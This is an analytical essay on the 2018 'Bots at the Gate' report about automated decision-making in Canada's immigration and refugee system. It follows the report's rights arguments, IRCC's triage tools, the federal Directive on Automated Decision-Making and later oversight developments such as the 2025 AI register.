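# "Bots at the Gate": the 2018 report on automated decisions in Canada's immigration and refugee system

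## What the report examined and what it found in 2018

*Bots at the Gate*, by Lex Gill and Petra Molnar, is an 88-page report on automated decision-making in Canada's immigration and refugee system. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which studies information technology, human rights and global security, published it on 26 September 2018 with the International Human Rights Program, an advocacy programme in the university's Faculty of Law. Gill was a research fellow at the Citizen Lab, and Molnar was a lawyer and researcher at the programme. The report's central claim is that using automated tools to support or replace human judgment in this field threatens to violate Canadian and international human rights law. Gill and Molnar argued that non-citizens often have weaker rights protections and less legal help than citizens, so a carelessly adopted tool could deepen existing disadvantages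 and even lead to unjust deportations.

In the University of Toronto news article *U of T's Citizen Lab, international human rights program explore dangers*, Samer Muscati, the programme's director, described the report's focus on potential harm as unusual for both publishers. He said they chose it because a system is much easier to change while people are still designing it. The two researchers did not oppose automation outright. In a passage that the programme reprinted in *Excerpts from "Bots at the Gate"*, they wrote that automation could benefit both the immigration system and applicants if used carefully, with human rights at the centre.

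### Who decides, and how freely

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), a federal department, decides applications for visas, permanent residence and citizenship. Its officers apply two tests. The eligibility test is whether an applicant meets the programme's criteria, such as whether a would-be visitor is likely to leave when the visit ends. The admissibility test is whether security, criminal, health or similar grounds bar the person from Canada. A refugee claim made inside the country normally goes instead to a tribunal, the Refugee Protection Division of the Immigration and Refugee Board. According to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, Canada received over 64,000 asylum claims in 2019, then a record, and gained 341,180 new permanent residents.

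IRCC also handles pre-removal risk assessments and humanitarian and compassionate applications. In a pre-removal risk assessment, an officer decides whether a person facing deportation would be in danger if Canada sent them back. A humanitarian and compassionate application asks for an exemption from the ordinary immigration rules because of personal circumstances. Diana Robinson and Karina Vold, two researchers at Cambridge, wrote in Policy Options in August 2018 that officials deciding a humanitarian application consider the person's connections with Canada and the best interests of any children. They wrote that a risk assessment can depend on whether someone really holds the political opinions for which their home government would persecute them.

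Officers have no formula for deciding questions like these. Molnar wrote in Policy Options that October that both procedures are highly discretionary, that the reasons for refusal are often opaque, and that people fleeing violence and war often turn to these procedures as a last resort. A refused applicant can seek judicial review, in which a court checks whether the decision was fair and reasonable but does not decide the application again. Even then, the officer has an advantage, because immigration decision-makers receive great deference and the procedural safeguards around them are weak, as Molnar observed in a later article for Forced Migration Review.

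### Written rules and learned rules

An automated decision system here means any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. The research team gave much the same definition in an analysis for Worldcrunch, adding that the output may be a recommendation, an assessment or a decision. The definition is deliberately broad, covering both a program that checks whether a form has a signature and a model that estimates whether an applicant is lying.

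Those two programs might work quite differently. In the simpler design, people write the rules. IRCC (2023) assessed some of its triage tools, which sort applications by complexity or risk before an officer decides them, and reported that staff had written every rule from the programme's own criteria, without machine learning. In the other design, software works out the rules from old cases. Hubert Laferrière and Amanda McPherson, who presented the department's work at a symposium in April 2019, described a model of this kind in *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC*. It approved some visitors as eligible using rules that the department had derived from thousands of past officer decisions.

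An official who writes a rule can be asked to defend it, but a rule learned from past files reflects what officers tended to do, whether or not they were right. This was Molnar's main worry about training on those files. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because people can still read the rules that software has extracted from old decisions, which is not true of every machine-learning model. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that Canada "uses automated decision systems" until they know which kind, and for which decision.

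### What the evidence could show

Gill and Molnar worked mostly from documents, analysing public statements, policies, records and drafts from IRCC, the Treasury Board Secretariat (which sets administrative rules for the whole federal government) and other departments. They also compared similar projects in Australia and the United Kingdom, and met officials in Ottawa before publication to present the work. In February 2018 the two publishers had filed 27 access to information requests, the Canadian equivalent of freedom of information requests. Gill and Molnar were still waiting for responses when the report came out seven months later.

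The statutory limit is usually 30 days, as the border agency CBSA noted in its account of that year's requests, though the law lets departments extend it. Some of the silence may have been concealment, but IRCC was also handling more access requests than all other federal institutions combined. According to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Access at issue*, it received 62,234 in 2017–2018, against 42,021 for the rest, and many came from people seeking information on immigration files. A backlog would explain a late answer about as well as secrecy would. Public information was still limited in 2021, when a commentary from Toronto Metropolitan University described the government as selective in what it disclosed about its use of AI and said that little was publicly known about IRCC's visa pilot.

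Policies, drafts and tender notices are good evidence of what a department wants to build and what the law allows it to build, but poor evidence of how a running system behaves. Nobody could work out from them how often a tool made mistakes, whether it treated some nationalities worse than others, or how much weight officers gave to its output. For examples of harm that had already happened, the two researchers looked abroad, including to the United Kingdom, where the government had relied on voice-recognition software to accuse thousands of foreign students of cheating in English tests. A case like that shows that a government can trust a faulty tool, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate of any Canadian one.

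### Tools in use and tools on paper

The best-known finding is that Canada had been experimenting with automation in immigration since at least 2014. The executive summary, reposted by the settlement-sector site KM4S (2019), states more cautiously that the government had been "in the process of developing" a system of predictive analytics, software that estimates outcomes from past data. The system was to automate some of the work of immigration officials and help them evaluate some immigrant and visitor applications. VICE's *Experts warn of the creep of AI in Canada's immigration system* quoted the report as saying that such a system might judge the merits of an application, spot signs of fraud, and recommend acceptance or refusal. These descriptions don't establish that the system was already being used on real applications, since development can take years.

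By September 2018, however, IRCC was automating some decisions about visitors, though not about refugees. Laferrière and McPherson dated the start of its visa triage pilot to April 2018 for online visitor applications from China and to August for those from India. Their chart of whether humans or machines made each decision also included approvals of electronic travel authorisations, the online clearance that visa-exempt air travellers need. The department turned to automation because applications from China and India were growing fast and the minister had instructions to cut processing times.

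Gill and Molnar took recent announcements to mean that automation could extend beyond the tools already in use to a wider range of decisions. They gave three examples, each harder than the last: whether an application is complete, whether a marriage is "genuine", and whether someone should be designated a "risk". A computer can check whether an application is complete if it has the right checklist. Deciding whether a marriage is genuine depends on whether an officer believes the couple, and there is no agreed list of facts that proves it. Risk is even vaguer, and Molnar complained in the University of Toronto article that officials were discussing "high risk" and "fraudulent" applications without defining either term.

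The report goes through the stages of an application one at a time, partly because an early and apparently minor step can affect a later one. VICE highlighted the example of a program that flags an application as potentially fraudulent, which could prejudice the same person's claim for protection. Even if an officer makes the final decision, they may see that flag when making it.

Much of the publicity confused these categories. Castanet's headline, *AI use breaches rights*, presented a possible violation as one that had already happened. Canadian Lawyer's *Report says use of AI could be violating human rights* was more cautious in its title, but went on to say that the government had been using AI since 2014 and had turned immigrants and refugee claimants into lab rats. The International Human Rights Program's press release, *Canada's Adoption of AI in Immigration Raises Serious Rights Implications*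 (2018), also contributed to the confusion by opening with the claim that algorithms "are augmenting and replacing human decision-making" in the immigration and refugee system. This was partly true of routine visitor applications from China, because the pilot could approve eligibility without an officer reviewing that part. For refugee-related decisions, there was evidence only of plans. The Logic's later retrospective, *Bots in the bureaucracy*, fairly said that AI might not have been making determinations in 2018, "but the prospect was there."

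### The April 2018 request to suppliers

The strongest evidence for that prospect was a request for information, a document in which a government asks companies what they could build before it commits to buying anything. IRCC and the Department of Justice wanted an "Artificial Intelligence Solution" for humanitarian and compassionate applications and pre-removal risk assessments. Carleton University's *Governing ethical AI* quotes from the request, in which the two departments sought a tool to analyse large volumes of immigration litigation data. They expected the results to help with policy positions, "program decisions and program guidance." They also mentioned using historical data to find the factors that predict success in litigation, and giving this information to administrative decision-makers.

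On its face this is a tool for government lawyers. When a refused applicant goes to court, the lawyers would like to know how similar cases ended and whether this one is worth fighting. But administrative decision-makers are the officials who decide applications, and their appearance in the request is what caught the authors' attention. They concluded that the technology would screen cases for strategic legal purposes and might, in the longer term, help officials reach their conclusions. Robinson and Vold had gone further a month earlier in Policy Options. They discussed the project as AI for "immigration screening", and thought it unlikely that a machine could reliably judge whether a person holds a political opinion, given how badly the algorithms of the time extracted meaning and intent from human statements. (They were otherwise fairly hopeful, and expected faster processing at lower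 cost and with less human bias.)

The government's next public description was narrower. In January 2020, Public Services and Procurement Canada (2020) issued *Litigation Support Solution*, a notice to qualified suppliers. It specified a tool that would search publicly available court decisions on the two procedures, identify trends and predict litigation outcomes. The tool would serve up to 75 users across several departments. The department ruled out automated decision-making "in any form" and said the tool was not intended for front-end decision-makers, the officials who decide applications.

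Gill and Molnar probably did not misread the request, since the 2018 wording named administrative decision-makers and program decisions. The departments may have changed their plans after the criticism, or they may have always meant a tool for lawyers and described it loosely. The notice gives no reason for the exclusion. The project as specified in 2020 would not have assessed anyone's risk of torture. It could still have had an indirect effect, because predicting which refusals would survive in court could help a department learn how to write them.

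### The power Parliament had already granted

The Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, the main immigration statute, would hardly have prevented IRCC from going further. In June 2015 Parliament added Part 4.1, headed "Electronic Administration", to the Act through the *Economic Action Plan 2015 Act, No. 1*, a budget law that also dealt with matters such as First Nations property taxation. The government brought Part 4.1 into force in October 2017, six months before the request to suppliers.

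The key provision, subsection 186.1(5) of the *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001) as it now stands, allows the minister to use an electronic system, "including an automated system", to make a decision or determination. An officer may do the same, or use the system in examining a person, if the minister has made it available. The subsection opens with "for greater certainty", a phrase drafters use to confirm a power rather than create one. It covers visas, humanitarian applications and pre-removal risk assessments. It does not mention members of the Immigration and Refugee Board, so it does not expressly cover the tribunal that hears refugee claims.

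Part 4.1 does very little to balance this. It does not distinguish easy decisions from hard ones, and it sets no standard of accuracy. It gives applicants no right to learn that software was used in their case or to have a person re-examine the case. The Act allows the cabinet to make regulations on the technology and the procedures but does not require it to.

In the explanatory note to the *Canada Gazette*'s *Order Fixing the Day on which this Order is registered* (2017), the government acknowledged "potential policy and legal concerns" about advanced analytics and automation. But it expected the order itself to have no privacy or operational implications, because the provisions only authorised electronic means and any future regulations would consider such questions. According to the note, the Commons committee on citizenship and immigration had held one hearing on the immigration provisions,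 with four witnesses, including representatives of the department and an immigration lawyer. By April 2019, Laferrière and McPherson were telling their audience that a strong legal foundation was not enough on its own to move forward with automation and AI.

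## Why the report held that automation threatens applicants' rights

A law that permits automated decisions does not by itself violate anyone's rights. Gill and Molnar had to explain why using that power would be especially dangerous in immigration, and their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Immigration and refugee law gives officials a great deal of discretion.
2. The safeguards around their decisions are weak, and applicants have few resources for using them.
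3. A wrong decision can lead to deportation and, for some people, to torture or death.
4. An automated system can repeat one error across thousands of files.

Gill and Molnar concluded that the government should build human rights protections into automated decision systems before adopting them, because fixing a system later doesn't help someone who has already been deported.

Discretion matters because it leaves no agreed right answer to check the software's answers against, so mistakes are hard to see. In *A Human Rights Analysis of Automated Decision Making*, a set of slides about the report, Molnar added that immigration law's links with national security law weaken oversight further.

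The mention of torture is literal, since a danger of torture is one of the grounds for claiming protection in Canada. Until June 2002, people could claim protection only on the grounds in the UN Refugee Convention, such as persecution for their religion or political opinion, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Persons in need of protection*. The current Act added others, including this one. Gill and Molnar wrote that error or bias in deciding such a claim could expose the person to torture. An MP later read their sentence back to a committee witness, according to openparliament.ca. Smaller errors also cause harm. Molnar's examples in *Policy Options* included lost work or studies, long family separations, and detention for months or years.

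The four premises did not all apply to the same applications in 2018, though. The visitor visas in IRCC's pilot were numerous, but a wrong refusal usually means a missed trip or family visit. In pre-removal risk assessments, where lives can be at stake, automation was still only planned. The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about possible future uses of automation than as a description of its uses at the time.

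### Which rights, and how a tool could infringe them

Gill and Molnar relied on the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution, and on treaties that Canada has ratified. According to Worldcrunch, the treaties included the Refugee Convention, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the convention against racial discrimination.

The threat to equality comes mostly through proxies. A proxy is a fact that stands in for something the decision-maker can't observe. Nobody can observe today whether a visitor will leave Canada next summer, but the file shows where the applicant has travelled before, so a program may treat a thin travel history as a sign of risk. Someone whose country is poor, or whom other governments have refused visas, will tend to have a thin travel history for reasons that have little to do with honesty. The International Human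 Rights Program named appearance, religion and travel patterns as markers that could mislead a tool in this way and hide bias behind an appearance of neutrality. Deleting nationality from the data would not solve the problem, because travel, language and income reveal much of the same information. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination: the rule mentions no protected group but falls harder on one. (Officers use proxies too, and some of them are decent evidence.)

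Both the data that goes into a system and the results it produces can threaten applicants' privacy. A fraud flag, for example, is new personal information about an applicant, who may never learn that it exists. Molnar also noted a tension between collecting as little data as possible, which protects privacy, and collecting more to prevent harm. A department that records nothing about ethnicity, for instance, will struggle to check whether its tool treats ethnic groups differently.

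Simple errors can threaten the rights to life, liberty and security of the person. If software wrongly marks an account of persecution as doubtful and an official accepts that assessment, the applicant may be detained or removed to a dangerous country.

It is harder to argue that automation threatens applicants' freedom of movement, since the Charter gives only citizens a right to enter Canada. The concern makes more sense when applied to tracking refugees' movements. In an extract reprinted by the International Human Rights Program, Gill and Molnar warned that technologies for predicting refugee flows could encourage discrimination and loss of liberty. A government could use these predictions to prepare to receive refugees or to stop them.

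Surveillance also threatens freedom of association, religion and expression, because people who expect officials to study their contacts and posts may change how they behave. Just Security's *DHS Must Evaluate and Overhaul its Flawed Automated Systems* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security searches travel records, social media data and visa applications for patterns, and uses those patterns to decide who may enter and who gets an intrusive inspection. An applicant who knows this might delete a political post or skip a pilgrimage. The US example supports a worry about what Canada could adopt, but it is not evidence that Canada already had similar systems.

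These rights might not protect applicants much in practice. A legal scholar who reviewed a later article by Molnar in Jotwell praised the report, but was less hopeful than Molnar that human rights law could contain the risks.

### A feedback loop in numbers

In the slides, Molnar also warned of feedback loops, in which a system's results become the data that people use to build or justify it. In an invented example of such a loop, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, including 800 who are qualified. Officers never approve anyone unqualified. They have been approving all 800 qualified people from A but only 500 from B, so they have been refusing 300 qualified people from B.

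The department now introduces a rule that fast-tracks any group with a past approval rate above 70%. Group A, at 80%, qualifies, and the fast track approves the same 800 people more quickly. Group B, at 50%, stays in the ordinary queue, where the same officers again refuse 300 qualified people. At the end of the year, an analyst checks the rule against the new data and finds approval rates of 80% and 50%, as before, so the rule appears to have sorted the groups correctly.

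The analyst has compared officers' decisions with other decisions by the same officers. The data don't show which applicants were qualified, and finding out would require an independent review of a sample of B's refusals.

The original bias came from the officers, who were refusing those 300 people before the tool arrived and would go on doing so if the department switched it off. The tool makes everyone in B wait longer, qualified or not, and produces a statistic that makes the disparity look justified, which helps to preserve it. It does this without refusing any applications, so IRCC's later assurance that its tools never refuse anyone would not answer the objection. The British Home Office similarly defended a visa-sorting tool by saying that it allocated applications and did not decide them. It dropped the tool in August 2020, while a court challenge was pending.

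The loop could also widen the disparity. Suppose officers notice which files missed the fast track, become a little more suspicious of them, and approve 450 people from B instead of 500. The tool has contributed to 50 new wrongful refusals, and B's approval rate in next year's data will be 45%. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), guidance for US federal agencies, also warned that feedback can increase an AI system's bias over time. Whether a real tool preserves or widens a disparity depends on how officers react, and nobody can learn that by reading the code.

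### The accuracy duty in *Ewert*

Group B's problem is partly that nobody checked whether the measure was valid for its members. The Supreme Court of Canada had dealt with a similar failure in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), three months before the report came out. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He argued that researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no study had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

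The federal prison statute requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. Seven of the nine judges held that a tool's results count as such information and that the service had breached its duty. It had long known of concerns about cultural bias but kept using the tools without doing research it could have done. The other two judges thought the duty covered only record-keeping, so the service had to record scores correctly but did not have to show that they were valid.

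However, the court unanimously rejected Ewert's Charter claims. There was no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher conditions as a result.

Molnar concluded from the case that an obligation of accuracy "may be case and applicant specific". If so, a tool that performs well on average could still be unlawful when an official applies it to a kind of applicant for whom nobody has tested it. This could matter for a visa model built on past decisions, because those decisions may include very few from small countries.

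This reading of *Ewert* is plausible, but the court was interpreting a prison statute. The federal Privacy Act sets a nearly identical standard for personal information that government institutions use to make decisions about people, so the reasoning might carry over to immigration, though *Ewert* did not settle that. Ewert's Charter claim failed for lack of evidence about the tools' effects, and a visa applicant overseas would have even less chance of obtaining such evidence about IRCC's software.

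### Fair procedure and hidden reasons

Administrative law, which governs how officials make decisions, may be more useful in practice. It imposes a duty of procedural fairness, which requires decision-makers to be impartial, to tell affected people the case against them and to let them answer it. The duty is stricter when more is at stake, so a person facing removal can expect a fuller procedure than someone applying for a tourist visa.

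Suppose a program marks a visitor's file as high risk. The officer sees the mark, looks harder at the bank statements, finds them unconvincing and refuses the visa. The refusal letter mentions only the bank statements. The applicant can send better ones but can't answer the risk mark, because nobody has disclosed it. The mark may also compromise the officer's impartiality, even if the officer means to be fair, because people tend to trust a computer's output over their own judgment, which is known as automation bias. In National Magazine's *Automatic for the people*, the law professor Teresa Scassa said that even a tool that only approves people could lead to this bias, since an officer may approach the remaining files with suspicion.

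Judicial review may not catch any of this. A judge usually starts from the officer's written reasons and the record behind them, but in this example the reasons look sensible and the mark may not be in the record. In *Fair Process*, a master's thesis in law on IRCC's systems, Tao (2025) argued that failures to understand how decisions are made were harming review of both procedural fairness and reasonableness. He recommended writing procedural protections into the immigration statute so that officials get decisions right the first time.

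In 2018 there was, as Molnar wrote in Policy Options, a "serious lack of clarity" about how the courts would apply procedural fairness and the standard of review (how closely a court examines a decision) to an automated system. The Federal Court has since ruled on some of IRCC's tools. The law professor Paul Daly told National Magazine that these legal principles apply even if a statute authorises the technology.

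A department may also be unable to explain its own tool. Molnar warned in her slides that governments without in-house technical expertise could rely too heavily on private companies. An official who can't evaluate a supplier's product will have trouble telling a judge why it flagged someone.

### Failures in Australia, Britain and the United States

Robodebt, Australia's best-known failure of automation, illustrates Gill and Molnar's point about scale, though it involved social security rather than immigration. The scheme spread people's annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight, so people with irregular work could appear to owe money when they did not. *Technology and Public Law* reports that more than 600,000 people had incorrect or inflated debts, and that some waited on hold for eight hours when they called the agency.

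Robodebt involved no machine learning. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) called the algorithm comparatively simple and its harms "entirely predictable from the outset". Rules written by people are easier to inspect than learned ones, but that helps little if the people with authority don't inspect them, or inspect them and go ahead anyway.

The case of the students whom Britain accused of cheating in English tests is closer to immigration. Molnar put the number wrongfully deported at 7,000. That may be too high, since it is right only if all 7,000 were innocent and the government deported every one of them. Her team's article in Worldcrunch also overstated the software's role by saying that an algorithm "made a decision". Software produced the accusations, and officials chose to treat them as proof.

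Britain has since introduced AI tools into asylum work, including one that finds and summarises official information about conditions in asylum seekers' home countries. According to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), much of that information already consists of summaries, so caseworkers receive summaries of summaries. This lends some support to Gill and Molnar's fear that software would lose the nuance of complex claims. An evaluation found that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the tools' outputs, though their scepticism may make the tools safer to use.

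Molnar cited American algorithms that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and wrote that such algorithms had linked racialised communities with higher risk. One reason this can happen is that criminal records count arrests rather than crimes, so people in heavily policed neighbourhoods look more dangerous. Immigration data has the same weakness. It also can't show whether applicants who were refused visas would have gone home on time, whereas a court can find out whether a person it released was arrested again.

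### Are human officers any better?

The main difficulty for Gill and Molnar's argument is that every wrongful refusal in the invented example began with a human being. Officers can be biased, they are slow, and two of them may decide the same file differently. The Canadian Human Rights Commission described the system as "chronically backlogged and delayed". Langford (2020) argued that critics of automated public decisions deserve a hearing but should rely on evidence and weigh machine failure against human failure. The Administrative Conference of the United States similarly advised agencies to compare an AI system's biases with those of the system it would replace.

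Gill and Molnar accepted part of this. In her slides, Molnar acknowledged that automation could streamline services, improve access and shorten delays, and in some cases make decisions more transparent, regular and explainable. The department in the example could also use the same approval data to help group B, by sending that group's refusals to a second officer.

In the programme's press release, Lisa Austin, a University of Toronto law professor who advised on the report, responded to the comparison with humans. She said the legal system has many ways to deal with the "frailties of human decision making", but the old processes would not work for automated decisions. She may have had in mind cases like *Baker v. Canada* (1999), where the evidence of bias was in an immigration officer's written notes, which a risk score does not come with. The notes, on a woman's humanitarian application,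 appeared to hold her mental illness and number of children against her. The Supreme Court found a reasonable apprehension of bias and set the refusal aside.

Austin's reply is persuasive about how errors come to light, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If the safeguards around officers are as weak as Gill and Molnar maintained, existing remedies already miss many of officers' errors, and a well-tested tool might do better. Settling the question would require error rates for officers and software on comparable files, which neither side had in 2018.

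In National Magazine in 2022, Gill worried that governments adopt technology believing it to be more scientific or fair when they are really "reproducing the status quo, but faster and with less transparency". An apparently neutral score also makes a biased result harder to challenge. She suggested that IRCC start by automating checks for missing documents in student visa applications, well away from decisions that affect a person's liberty.

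## The seven recommendations and what the government did

Gill and Molnar wanted rules in place before the government automated anything more, and they ended their report with seven recommendations. By late 2026 the government had largely adopted one, a binding standard, and parts of three others.

| Recommendation | Outcome by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Publish and maintain a detailed report on every automated decision system in immigration | Partly. A federal AI register appeared in November 2025, with incomplete entries. |
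| 2. Freeze new systems until existing ones comply with a government-wide standard | No. IRCC kept adding tools. |
| 3. Adopt a binding standard for both new and existing systems | Mostly. The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019, but it left out older systems. |
| 4. Create an independent oversight body | No. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees the rules it drafts. |
| 5. Create a public method for deciding which processes are suitable for experiments with automation | Partly. A published questionnaire scores each project, but it puts no process off limits. |
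| 6. Make source code open by default, including code from private suppliers | Partly. The Directive required departments to release some code that the government owns. |
| 7. Launch a task force of officials, academics and civil society | Apparently not, though officials have consulted outsiders on the rules. |

The government did not impose a freeze. In January 2020 it was looking for a company to build the litigation tool. In April 2021 IRCC began using software to help decide whether the spouses of Canadian residents were eligible to immigrate, as The Logic reported. The *Open Government Portal* lists later IRCC assessments for Ukrainians' visas and work permits (January 2023), other work permits (September and November 2023), passports (April 2024 and August 2025) and study permit extensions (November 2025).

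Gill and Molnar might have accepted some of these tools, since they wanted the freeze to last only until existing systems complied with a standard. But the standard that the government adopted did not apply to existing systems, so departments could follow it to the letter without meeting that condition. (IRCC did later assess its visa triage system.)

### How the Directive works

The standard is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers, and the Secretariat is its staff. Jane Philpott, the board's president, announced the Directive in March 2019, hours before she resigned from cabinet, and according to Carleton University the public soon forgot about it. The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019. Departments had to comply by 1 April 2020, and it applies to systems they developed or bought after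 that date.

The Directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. An administrative decision, such as refusing a visa, is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'* (Reevely, 2021) gives an example of a use that falls outside the scope, predicting how much fuel fishery patrol boats will need. The Directive applies to any type of technology, so even a handful of if-then rules can be covered. It does not apply to a system that a department is only testing. The scope was unclear enough that the Secretariat later issued the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) to explain it.

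Before using a system, the department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score. The 2019 draft had 57 questions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or what the department has done to manage the risk. Riskier features add more points. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels, with cut-offs at 25%, 50% and 75%.

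Level I is for decisions with little or no impact, and any effects should be brief and reversible. Level II decisions have moderate effects that are probably reversible. At Level III the effects are high, ongoing and hard to reverse, and at Level IV they are very high and permanent. Under the 2023 version of the Directive, the main duties increase as follows:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
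| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation of any refusal | Individual explanation of any refusal | Individual explanation of any refusal |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
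| Human involvement | Optional | Optional | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results afterwards, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. But the Directive creates no new way to challenge one, so someone whose visa application IRCC refuses has the same remedies as before, mainly judicial review.

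### One tool's assessment

In November 2023 IRCC announced a tool for International Experience Canada, a programme that lets young people from abroad travel and work in the country. According to IRCC's *Automation to speed up processing of International Experience Canada work permits* (2023), the tool sorts applications by complexity and approves the eligibility of routine ones, using criteria that officers developed. An officer then decides whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision, and only an officer can refuse an application.

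IRCC's answers to the questionnaire put the tool at Level II, or moderate impact. A similar tool for people already working or studying in Canada was also rated Level II, with 52 points for risk and 35 for mitigation, according to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023). The respondent named on that form is "Various Stakeholders at IRCC", which means the department scored its own tool.

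Level II required IRCC to post a notice, explain refusals, analyse how the effects might differ between groups such as men and women, and find at least one expert reviewer. IRCC chose the data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, according to its *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. The team examined both the system and IRCC's assessment of it. The Directive allows a federal reviewer at this level, but another federal department is far less independent than the arm's-length body that Gill and Molnar wanted.

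The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a score of 30 for an employment insurance tool that uses machine learning to pick out the claims that most need recalculation. That score put the tool at Level I, which requires neither notice nor peer review. IRCC's work permit tools use rules written by people, yet they rank higher, presumably because more depends on the decisions they support.

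Even so, Level II looks low for immigration. In 2021 Benoît Deshaies, who then ran data and AI policy at the Secretariat, told The Logic that Levels III and IV might include decisions such as getting a visa to come to Canada and imprisonment. IRCC would probably answer that its tools only approve the easy part of a file and leave the rest to officers, but Teresa Scassa's worry about automation bias would still apply to what the officers decide.

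At Level II, the Directive would let software refuse an application with no human involved. IRCC's promise that only officers refuse applications is therefore its own policy, which it could change without breaching the Directive's human-involvement rule.

### Amendments, and what critics still want

Departments were slow to use the assessment. In October 2021 Reevely reported that they had completed only two, and described a draft internal review from that March. The reviewers had found that the Directive did not cover internal uses such as hiring, or tools that influence officials without making decisions, such as the face-matching software that Canadian police had used. They also found that it did not explicitly require departments to test models for bias. Scassa complained that the reviewers had studied the text of the Directive without asking whether anyone was using it.

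The total had reached five by the time Bitar, Hall and Deshaies wrote *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. The three officials blamed the low number on the pandemic, the Directive's start date and perhaps a lack of awareness. They found that nobody had defined a "meaningful explanation", that departments could keep peer reviews private, and that departments had to say little about why they wanted to automate. They also acknowledged that officers' trust in computer output could weaken human oversight. Penalties for breaking the Directive can range from extra training to fines for individuals, but the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone.

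Amendments that took effect on 25 April 2023 fixed several of these problems. They required departments to test the model as well as the data, and to publish at least a summary of the peer review before launch. New systems had until 25 October 2023 to comply, and existing ones had until 25 April 2024 to meet the added requirements. The amended Directive also calls for a review every two years instead of every six months.

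The fourth review went further. In November 2024 the Secretariat set out proposals in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), with publication of the changes planned for late spring 2025. They would require notice even at Level I, records of complaints and of cases where officers overrode the software, and recourse that is "timely, effective, and easy to access." After a refusal at Level II or above, the department would have to explain the main factors behind the software's output and how officers had used it. That would help the visitor in the earlier example, whose refusal letter didn't mention the risk mark. But the draft dropped the section requiring departments to release source code.

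*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from the AI governance group AIGS Canada, called for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The group modelled its proposals on nuclear power and aviation. These requirements may be excessive for a tool that sorts work permits, but less so for one that helps decide who faces deportation.

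The Canadian Bar Association's immigration section had a more basic objection, that none of this is law. In *Artificial Intelligence and automated decision-making in Immigration Law*, a letter to IRCC dated 24 January 2025, it praised the Directive but called for provisions on AI to be added urgently to both the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act and its regulations. It proposed basing them on twelve principles that Canada and other governments had endorsed in 2023, including explanations, opportunities to contest decisions and oversight throughout a system's life. By the time of the letter, 10 of the 23 published assessments were IRCC's.

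Molnar had made a similar point in 2019, when she welcomed the Directive but cautioned that it was "a directive, not legislation". The Treasury Board can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament, and any penalties are for the government to impose on its own officials. This flexibility has advantages, since Parliament would probably have revised a statute less often. Regulations might be a sensible compromise, because the Act already lets the cabinet make them.

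The letter's best evidence came from the Auditor General, who had examined IRCC's tool for spouses and partners applying from within Canada. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to manual processing, and those applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applications from some other countries, including India and South Korea, received automated eligibility decisions more often and moved faster than average. The Auditor General accepted that the manual files might be more complex, but found that IRCC had not examined how much of the delay was due to complexity.

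This is uncomfortably close to the invented group B, although nobody knows how many of the slower files deserved quick approval. IRCC nonetheless reported in *CIMM* (2023), a parliamentary briefing from that December, that nobody had found it in breach of the Directive and that it had received a perfect compliance score in a government management review. A department can apparently receive a perfect score without explaining a disparity of this size, which strengthens the case for recommendation 4. The Auditor General is independent but audits only selected programmes, usually after the tool has been in use for some time.

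In February 2026, the immigration law firm Bellissimo Law Group (2026) was still asking for legislated standards and independent audits with public findings. But it credited IRCC, which had by then adopted its first AI strategy, with distinguishing more clearly between uses of AI.

### What the federal register reveals about IRCC

The government took seven years to act on Recommendation 1. On 28 November 2025 it published its first AI register, which covers over 400 systems at 42 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers. Global News reported that Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, had already compiled a database of hundreds of federal uses.

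The Government of Canada (2025) describes the register as a "minimum viable product", a basic early version for gathering feedback. Officials assembled it from existing material, including impact assessments, answers to MPs and access to information requests, and warned that some entries were incomplete.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Most internal tools don't make decisions about the public, which partly explains why the register is so much longer than the list of impact assessments. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

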